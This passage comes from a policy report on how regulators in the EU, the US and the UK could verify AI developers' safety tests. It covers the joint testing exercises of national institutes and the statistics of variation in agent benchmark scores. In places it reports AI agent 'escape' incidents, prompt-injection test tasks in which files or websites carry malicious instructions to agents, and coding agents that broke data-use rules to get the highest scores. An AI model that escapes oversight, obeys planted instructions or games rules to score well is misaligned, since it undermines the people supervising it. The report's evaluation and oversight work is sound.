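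Before release, the EU relies more on testers the developer engages. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others have signed its Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Under the code, independent outsiders must evaluate each new leading model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They should have enough information, computing power and staff, and the code recommends at least 20 business days with the model. Where security allows, their access may include the model's written reasoning, data from its internal workings and a version with minimal safeguards. Meta has not signed and must show that it complies in another way. The outside testers may choose tests quite different from the developer's, so a developer can satisfy the code without anyone repeating the result it relies on.

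### What the Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems likelier. One group of requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

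DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies replied to the questions about safety. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though the companies must report them.

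Officials can draw a fair random sample of safety tests only from a complete list, and companies that fail to report every incident may also fail to report every test. Virkkunen suggested that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, though these might slip to January. The same people said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission had not yet used Article 92 to test either company's models, so nobody knows how quickly a developer would hand over weights or how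 well the rule on logging would work.

In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a group of campaign organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament argues that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The group wants the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power. It also wants the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

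### Staff and money

Few people are available to do this work in Brussels. Published counts of the team that supervises the most capable models range from about 35 to about 40. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, tportal gives 37, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September. These small differences may reflect new arrivals or different dates. The team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

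The whole AI Office has about 145 employees, according to an official cited in Dagens PS's Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The article says supervising the strongest models will probably take more than 150 people. It attributes slow recruitment largely to rigid EU salaries, which cannot easily compete with pay at AI companies. Christoph cites the organisation Pour Demain, which similarly recommends at least 160 staff by 2030. Pour Demain also signed the letter calling for stronger enforcement, so its estimate comes from an advocate. Even so, the present team is less than a tenth the size of EPA's vehicle laboratory in 2017.

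AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Office is adding 38 people, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* mentions about 40 new contract posts in two of its units. These may be the same posts, so adding the figures could count them twice. The Office can also draw on the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, whose tasks include supporting model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Advisers can help choose and interpret tests, but someone still has to install the software and investigate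 failures.

The choice of tests matters more because the Office has so few staff. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, warned in the Dagens PS article against spending all the Office's enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks are in the headlines. The Office could follow her advice by choosing some tests at random across every category of risk.

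### The United States

American state laws mostly regulate how developers manage risk. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and work with outsiders. Kodama and Chen point out that the framework is legally binding. A developer that breaks its own commitments can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

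Under this law, the state can punish a developer for skipping a test it promised to run, but nobody has to repeat the test. A developer could promise in its framework that an outside body will repeat a sample of its tests. The state could then enforce that promise, but the developer decides whether to make it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. An employee might reveal that the company had hidden its worse results, which would be far cheaper than discovering the concealment by re-running the tests. But this works only if someone inside the company knows about the problem and is willing to report it.

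New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is much like California's law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws regulate developers' conduct and do not require a second run of their tests.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can do much of their work by reading records and interviewing staff, so a duty to undergo an audit does not by itself require tests to be repeated. In California, two bills were introduced in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill gave state officials the job of re-running tests.

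The White House accord of September 2026 between the federal government and leading AI companies is voluntary, so it cannot require anyone to repeat a test. The government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Such agreements can lead to a re-run if both sides want one, but a company that expects an embarrassing result has less reason to cooperate.

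### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body with experienced testers. It is not a regulator, and no statute lets it demand access to a developer's model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, while the European Commission had met with the company four or five times and still had no access. The EU's powers had not yet taken effect. The episode shows that a body with technical skill and a good relationship with a developer can get access without legal powers, but Anthropic could have refused.

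The institute also has substantial funding. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, a Budget package of more than £600 million includes £120 million for the institute and a further £165 million for a biosecurity initiative with its own laboratory. If the laboratory tests how much AI models help people with biological work, it could repeat studies that software alone cannot score. These totals do not show how much the institute can spend on testing each year.

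| Law or body | What it provides | Must anyone repeat a developer's test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office can demand access and test a model | No, but the Office may choose to |
| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders evaluate most new leading models of companies that have signed | No; outsiders may use different tests |
| California SB 53 | Binding safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
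| New York RAISE Act | More detailed frameworks and faster incident reports from 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | An audit alone does not require it |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | No |
| CAISI | Tests under agreements with developers | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests with developers' cooperation | No |

### Should there be a licence?

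A licensing regime would settle some of these uncertainties. The developer would have to supply the evidence before release, and the authority could make approval depend on a successful re-run. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examine whether this model, which they call approval regulation, suits the most advanced AI. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration. After a company has tested a new medicine in trials, the agency decides whether the company may sell it.

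Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why a simple copy of that system would fit AI badly. The product is hard to define because developers can modify a model or combine it with other software after approval. Regulators are very unsure what harms to look for, so they may not know which experiments to demand. The risks can also affect people who don't use the product, and responsibility is divided among the companies that build, adapt and deploy a model.

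A supporter of licensing could answer the objection about the product by proposing that each approval cover one checkpoint and a stated set of tools and safeguards. This would work for a model that only the developer hosts, though frequent updates would mean many applications. It would work badly for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can change it after approval. But public weights are a reason to test before release, because copies would remain on other people's computers even if the Commission ordered a recall under Article 93.

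The uncertainty about harm is harder to answer. Drug trials measure effects on patients, but many AI safety tests use stand-in tasks whose connection to real harm is disputed. If officials license a model because they reproduced its score on a poor test, the approval may give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers justify the assumptions behind their tests, which would expose this weakness but not fix it.

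Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They think that experience with other forms of AI regulation and better testing methods could overcome some of the difficulties. Officials could gain that experience under the EU's present powers, using Article 92 to learn which tests they can repeat reliably before any government makes a licence depend on them. In the meantime, however, the developer decides when to release a model, and officials might not start investigating until something has gone wrong.

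### Public or private testers

A government that wants tests repeated can share the work with private firms. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need partial or full access to a model's inner workings. Under their proposal, private firms under public oversight could do more of the tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, as well as audits of a company's management and security. Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees.

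Payment is another reason to prefer public testers, besides the severity of the possible harm and the sensitivity of the information. A private tester that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to avoid awkward findings. The Commission's rules on independence address this risk by looking at contracts from the previous year. Public officials face pressure too. Bloomberg notes that formal EU proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

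The case for private testers is mainly practical. They can pay higher salaries and hire specialists faster than the Commission, whose team of fewer than 50 people would struggle to repeat a wide range of tests alone. Outsiders can also notice what a regulator misses, as university researchers did when they tested Volkswagen's diesels on the road.

Article 92 allows a compromise in which the Commission obtains access by legal order, chooses the test and appoints private experts to run it. The developer then does not choose the tester or control what the tester sees. The Commission would still need enough skilled staff to notice if the experts had run the wrong version or misread a failure. Stein and colleagues' argument for direct public involvement is stronger for the tests most likely to decide whether a model stays on the market, because a mistake in those tests could be dangerous and few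 outsiders could check it.

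## When government institutes ran the same test on the same model

The AI Office's powers are new, but government testers have been comparing their results since 2024. In joint exercises, teams from different countries ran the same tests on the same model and tried to explain why their scores differed. Although they were checking each other's results rather than a developer's, they met many of the problems that a licensing body would face.

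The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, organised the first exercise in October and November 2024 as a pilot before its first meeting. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download and which newer models have long since overtaken. They used public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Leading models already scored close to the maximum on both, but this did not matter to the institutes because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama.

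### An error in the maths test

On GSM8K, Singapore initially got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart.

The teams shared their code and the model's replies, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two technical details. One was the limit on the length of a reply. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, its reply ends without an answer, and the software marks the problem wrong. The other was parsing, the step in which software extracts the final answer from the reasoning. If the software extracts the wrong text, it can mark a correct solution wrong. After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

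If Singapore ran all 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, the correction changed the result on about 83 of them. In a test of a dangerous ability, the same kind of mistake would make a model look safer than it is.

The UK and US scores remained 1.6 points apart. The institutes gave margins of 0.6 points for the UK and 0.5 for the US, which match one standard error (a measure of chance variation) for a test of this length. Chance alone would produce a gap of 1.6 points or more between two independent tests about one time in 25. The UK team seems to have used different worked examples, which may explain the gap. The network described the results as aligned and went no further, which is reasonable for researchers, but a licensing body would need to have decided in advance whether a 1.6-point difference counted as agreement.

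### A choice in the reading test

On SQuAD2.0, the three teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much this would change the score.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). If the correct answer is "Charles Darwin" and the model replies "It was Charles Darwin", precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1, their harmonic mean, is 67%. Instructions to answer briefly can therefore raise the score even if the model understands the text no better. The US lead may have come partly from shorter answers and partly from better reasoning.

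The US team had put more work into elicitation. None of the three teams had made a mistake, so debugging could not have closed the gap. Averaging the scores would not have helped either, because the average, 77.8, does not describe any of the three set-ups.

The relevant score depends on the developer's claim. If the developer says that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, testers should use the highest score from a fair attempt, since a determined user would also try to improve the prompts. If the claim is that ordinary customers rarely get invented answers, a score from ordinary prompts is more useful. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across different prompts. They also discussed pre-registration, in which testers write down their method before they see any results so that they cannot choose whichever prompt supports their conclusion.

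An official cannot tell from the size of a gap whether an error or elicitation caused it. The error on GSM8K produced a gap of 6.5 points, while the legitimate difference between the UK and the US on SQuAD2.0 was 9.4 points. The official would have to examine the code and the transcripts to find the cause.

### One shared set-up

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. The network had agreed on prompts and software before the cybersecurity tests began. The UK ran those tests, and other members studied the logs with the same software. This saved much of the time that the pilot teams had spent reconciling their methods.

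A common set-up can hide errors. If all three teams had used Singapore's original software in the pilot, they would probably all have scored about 90% on GSM8K and seen no reason to look for a fault.

The second exercise also included a small re-run. Singapore tested two models in ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin Chinese and Japanese tests to see whether the computers and software running the model affected the results. The network did not publish separate figures for the re-run. It did report that human reviewers found errors by the AI model that graded the replies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

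### When AI graders and people disagree

The third exercise measured this problem in more detail. It tested AI agents, and the network released the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. Participating countries translated the tasks and graded the agents' behaviour in languages their staff knew well. Two other AI models, Model C and Model D, graded the same attempts. Singapore kept the models' grades off the main grading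 sheet so that they would not influence the human graders.

Model C's pass-or-fail judgments of the agent differed from the human graders' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D's differed on 23% to 41%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

Sometimes the AI graders misunderstood the task. In one case, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless. In other cases, the agent started a harmful task, then paused to ask the user a question. The human graders failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. One AI grader recorded an "outright refusal" even though it acknowledged that the agent had begun the task.

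The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, so their errors did not cancel out. If a grader disagrees with people on 36 of 156 tasks (23%), and is too lenient on 27 and too strict on nine, it passes the agent on 18 more tasks than people would. That raises the agent's pass rate by about 11.5 percentage points. A licensing body could not apply the same correction to every language, because in Mandarin both graders were stricter than people.

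Human graders are an imperfect standard. The participants disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it first. When a case was unclear, some graders marked it "not applicable", while others chose a pass or a fail. Some of the measured disagreement therefore reflects unclear rules, and a second team of human graders might also differ from the first.

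### Settings and faulty test machines

The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity part on two openly available models, Model E and Model F. They used the Cybench hacking exercises and another 79 from the Intercode benchmark. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. All three testers started from the same settings, then each varied different ones, so the results give more evidence about which settings matter than about how closely the three testers' scores agree.

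Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next token. Model E solved fewer exercises at high temperatures, while Model F's results hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that two other settings explain the difference. Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens at each step, and a second limit excluded the least likely of those. Model E had neither limit. An official who copied the temperature but not these limits could therefore get a different score.

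The key findings in the full report wrongly attribute the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error. The detailed analysis attributes the decline to Model E in three separate places. A regulator who read only the summary could adjust the wrong model's settings.

**Token limits.** Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes on Cybench, even though the model had used up the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. The testers also used the finished attempts to estimate the effect of lower limits, counting a success only if the model had used fewer tokens than the lower limit allowed. Both models had nearly reached their best scores before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, which might make better use of the extra tokens. A licensing body should therefore not lower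 the limit for a new model just because an old one did not need the extra tokens.

Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each exercise but changed little between five and ten. On about half of the Intercode exercises, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the rule for combining attempts would greatly affect the score.

Some failures had little to do with the models' abilities. In one Intercode exercise, both models failed all ten attempts. The transcripts included an attempt to download a file that the test machine could not reach, although a person could open it in an ordinary browser. In another exercise, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

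A keyword search of the Intercode logs found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults did not necessarily cause all of these failures, since an agent can get round a fault and then fail for another reason. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would probably have solved many of the affected exercises anyway. Still, the faults may have lowered the scores.

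### Singapore and South Korea build their own tests

The network changed its mandate and name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It met in Seoul in July (UK AISI, 2026). The network does not appear to have published an exercise since its third, but two of its members, Singapore and South Korea, published a joint study in June 2026 that comes closer to an independent rebuild.

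*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 office and customer-service scenarios, six designed by each institute. In one, an agent has to email a business partner a summary of a meeting without revealing that its own company is thinking of suing that partner. Both institutes ran every scenario ten times on each of the same three agent models. They used the same scoring criteria and AI grader, but each built its own software. The table shows how often the agent did everything correctly and safely.

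| Agent model and scenarios | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Singapore's scenarios | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B, Singapore's scenarios | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C, Singapore's scenarios | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Model A, South Korea's scenarios | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B, South Korea's scenarios | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Model C, South Korea's scenarios | 19.2% | 18.3% |

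Five of the six pairs of scores differ by no more than five points, which is encouraging for anyone rebuilding a test. The sixth pair, Model B's scores on Singapore's scenarios, differs by 23 points. With 60 runs behind each score, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred.

The gap arose because Model B more often failed to complete the task correctly on the Korean software. Safety was nearly the same in both countries, with Model B handling data safely in all 60 runs in Singapore and in 59 of 60 in South Korea. The scoring rule also made the difference look larger, because a single missed criterion fails the whole run. When the institutes counted individual correctness criteria instead, Model B met 91.3% in Singapore and 85.6% in South Korea.

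The two set-ups differed in several ways that might have affected the results. In both, another AI model played the user. In Singapore this model talked to the agent directly, while in South Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask it a question. The institutes also set different limits on the length of a run and connected the agent to different versions of some tools. Baek and colleagues treated these differences as part of the design and did not trace the gap in results to a particular cause.

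Similar totals can also hide differences. Model C completed South Korea's scenarios correctly in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of South Korea's, but the combined scores for correctness and safety from the two sets of runs were less than one point apart. An agent can look safe because it never gets far enough to do harm. In one run, an agent that should have removed secrets from a set of software reports read only their titles. The AI grader counted this as safe handling, while the human reviewer said the run had not tested the agent's ability to remove secrets.

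The AI grader did much better in this study than the graders in the third exercise. When people checked about a tenth of the runs, they agreed with it on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in South Korea. Baek and colleagues attribute this to their detailed yes-or-no questions. For example, the grader had to check whether any email contained an API key, not "sensitive information". But the earlier exercise measured agreement on whole tasks, which is stricter because one wrong answer can change the verdict on a run. By that measure, agreement in Singapore was 91.7%. The tasks and models also differed, so better questions may explain only part of the improvement. A licensing body could still ask applicants to write their criteria this way, because it would make the scoring easier to repeat.

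### What a regulator would lack

The pilot teams could settle their differences on GSM8K partly because they all had the same published weights. An applicant's model will often be secret and unreleased, so officials would need legal access to the exact checkpoint. Singapore and South Korea could run their tests through ordinary API access, including on two models with closed weights, but an API gives officials no proof of which version they are testing.

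The institutes also shared their code and logs freely, and much of their material came from public benchmarks. A developer, however, may regard its harness as a trade secret. A regulator with strong powers could demand it anyway. It would still need staff who could read unfamiliar code and find mistakes like Singapore's parsing error.

Officials could hold weekly calls with a developer's engineers, as the pilot teams did with each other, but a developer about to release a model might not want to spend the time. The pilot ran over two months, even though it used an ordinary public model and simple tests.

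None of the institutes had anything to lose, which is the hardest condition to reproduce. Singapore could correct its score by more than six points without losing a sale or a legal case. An applicant would have a strong reason to look for faults in an official result that made its model look dangerous, but little reason to do so if the result made the model look safe. The two sides would also miss any error they shared if they examined the code only when their scores differed, so officials would have to check some tests on which both sides agreed.

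## Repeating automated agent tests: how much scores vary and what it costs

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes got different scores partly because their software and prompts differed. An AI agent's score can also change even when the model, the harness and the tasks stay the same. A licensing body that re-runs a developer's agent test will therefore rarely get exactly the same score. It needs to know how large a gap chance alone can produce before it questions a result, and the size of that gap also determines how many runs it has to pay for.

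### Sixty thousand attempts at one test

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI found to be partly flawed. Each model was tested in two harnesses, and in each harness at two temperatures, which set how random the model's output is. The researchers put each of these 12 configurations through all 500 problems ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task, while a run is one pass through the whole test.

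Most published scores come from a single run. In the KTH study, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. With one harness, for example, Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the problems in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A developer with those ten results could have truthfully reported either figure. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

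Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more repeatable, although the model should then always pick the most likely token and produce the same output each time. In four of the six pairings of model and harness, the scores varied more at temperature 0 than at the normal setting, and in the other two they varied equally. With ten runs each, the increases may be due to chance. The change also lowered some scores. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4%, about a third fewer, at temperature 0 in the same harness.

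### Why identical runs diverge

Each token an agent writes depends on all the earlier ones, including the results its tools returned, so a tiny difference near the start can change the whole attempt. In one example from the KTH study, Qwen3-32B, run at temperature 0, had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Two attempts were identical for 93 tokens, until the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, it looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

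At temperature 0, repeated attempts start to differ largely because of rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how a server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In one harness, two attempts by DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at the fifth token at the normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very early in the attempt.

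Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more on longer tasks, because small differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this directly. Both of their harnesses kept the full history of each attempt. Many commercial agents instead summarise older material to save space, which may add further variation.

Some differences between runs arise because the model itself has changed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some hosting companies replace a model's weights behind the same address without notice. An official who spread ten runs over a month could mistake such a replacement for ordinary variation. Holding the weights avoids this problem. With only API access, an official can at least run the test in a short period and compare the earliest results with the latest.

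### A smaller test with an AI judge

Scores on LiveMCPBench vary much more. The benchmark has 95 tasks in which an agent must find and use the right tools from a large collection. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran it 23 times with the same model and settings and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent completed 18 more tasks in the best run than in the worst.

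Scores vary this much partly because the benchmark has few tasks. If results vary independently from task to task, the standard deviation of run scores shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark with 500 tasks of the same kind would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points instead of 5.4.

The grading adds more variation. For each task, one call to a language model writes a list of criteria for success, and another judges the agent's work against them. The software produces a new list every time, so the same work can be judged by a stricter standard in one run than in another. Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the agent's work and the grading together, so their figures do not show how much each contributed. A licensing body could measure the grading's contribution cheaply by saving one set of attempts and grading it several times.

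Repeating a test does not remove scoring errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer-service task in which the user cancels two flight bookings and asks for the total cost of the others. The correct answer is $708, but the scoring software looks for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. An agent that answers correctly will therefore fail in every run. The team also reviewed LiveMCPBench and found that the automatic verdict disagreed with human experts on 29 of the 95 tasks. They promote a rival benchmark in the same paper, so they had a reason to look hard for faults, but the 23 scores are simple counts.

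### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose the developer reports the average of *m* runs and the licensing body gets the average of *n* runs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a single run. Averaging cancels some of the variation, so the developer's average has a standard deviation of *s*/√*m* and the licensing body's has one of *s*/√*n*. Squaring these two figures, adding them and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the gap between the averages, *s*√(1/*m* + 1/*n*). If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and both teams are measuring the same thing, the gap will stay within 1.96 of its standard deviations 95% of the time. A gap is therefore notable when it is larger than:

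1.96 × *s* × √(1/*m* + 1/*n*)

The table gives this tolerance for the median standard deviation in the KTH study and for the one on LiveMCPBench.

| Developer's runs | Licensing body's runs | Tolerance if *s* = 1.5 | Tolerance if *s* = 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.2 points | 15.0 points |
| 1 | 8 | 3.1 points | 11.2 points |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 8 | 8 | 1.5 points | 5.3 points |

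If the developer ran the test only once, extra official runs soon add little. However many there are, the tolerance at *s* = 1.5 cannot fall below 2.9 points, because chance still affects the developer's single score. A licensing body could therefore require applicants to run important tests several times and report every result.

The formula is an approximation. It assumes that scores are normally distributed, that runs are independent, that both teams' scores vary equally and that *s* is known. Bjarnason and colleagues checked whether their scores looked normal, and 11 of the 12 configurations passed, but ten runs can reveal only a large departure from normality. If officials have to estimate *s* from three runs on each side, the formula needs 2.78 in place of 1.96 because the estimate is uncertain. About one honest result in 20 will still fall outside the tolerance, so a gap that large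 is a reason to read the logs but doesn't prove misconduct.

Officials can get a rough upper limit for *s* before anyone repeats the test. If an agent solves a share *p* of *N* tasks and the tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of a run's score is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For the 40 Cybench hacking exercises and a score of 50%, this gives 7.9 points, and if each side runs the test once, the tolerance is about 22 points. The true standard deviation is usually lower, because an agent solves some tasks every time and others never. DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4% in one harness gives a limit of 2.1 points, compared with a measured 1.5. On LiveMCPBench, the measured 5.4 points slightly exceeds the limit of 4.7. That may be chance, or something may have affected many tasks at once in some runs.

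### How many runs are enough

A gap inside the tolerance does not prove that the two results agree. If the true difference is 3 points and each side runs the test once, the officials would detect it only about 29% of the time at *s* = 1.5 and about 7% of the time at *s* = 5.4.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, they need enough runs for the gap to exceed the tolerance by another 0.84 standard deviations. Since 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8, the number of runs on each side is:

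*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *s* / gap)²

Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 4 runs per side at *s* = 1.5 and about 51 at *s* = 5.4. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. Before ordering runs, officials should decide how large a difference would change their decision about the model. If the smallest error that matters is 10 points, 5 runs per side are enough even on a test as variable as LiveMCPBench.

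More recent evidence also suggests that a few runs can mislead. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) report 584 attempts by coding agents, made in September 2026, to improve the same program for predicting flight delays. One part of the study made 52 attempts with each of six pairings of agent and model, and results varied more between identical attempts than between the averages of the six pairings. When they compared agents on the same model using the average of three attempts with each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling apart the most different agents on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 attempts with each. These numbers apply to one job, so they don't show how much the total score on a benchmark with many tasks would vary.

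In ten of the 312 attempts in that part of the study, including the seven with the highest scores, the agent's program broke the rules about which data it could use. An official who compared only the best results would have been comparing attempts that broke the rules, so it makes sense to check the logs before calculating averages.

The rule for combining attempts can change a score by far more than the tolerance. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. For a dangerous capability, the at-least-once score may be more relevant, because an attacker can often try again.

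### When the harness changes

The tolerance allows only for chance variation, and a different harness can change the score much more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended and later stopped supporting. The model scored 45.9% in a standard harness that testers use to compare models and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor, and the two harnesses differ in many ways.

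Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness passed the model's requests to its tools and did little else. The most elaborate one also condensed the history, retried failed steps, checked the model's work and returned to an earlier point when something went wrong. Replacing the simplest harness with the most elaborate one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. With the same harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

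Each of those scores is an average of two runs. If the standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified is 1.5 points for 500 problems, it should be about 3.4 for 100, which gives a tolerance of about 6.6 points. The effect of the harness exceeds that tolerance, but the differences between the models do not. Zhang and colleagues report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but chance could explain many of those reversals.

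The KTH data contain an even larger gap. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in one harness, which allowed 500 tool uses per attempt, and 34.9% in the other, which allowed 100. The different limits may explain part of the gap. Another 20 runs would have made officials more certain of the gap but would not have narrowed it.

Models tend to perform better in their developers' own harnesses. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness. A regulator that used only SWE-agent would have underestimated the model by about 15 points.

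*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied the problem with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to work out for itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 out of 100 on the public games in a simple harness, while harnesses developed with human guidance reach 100. Engineers could study the public games as they worked, so the higher score may not carry over to new ones. Lehmann and Vahdati also asked models to write their own harnesses. The 27 attempts scored from zero to nearly the maximum, so a licensing body should not assume that a harness written by an AI model is a neutral standard. Scores also varied by chance when the harness stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 4 points across ten evaluations of one finished harness on 20 games.

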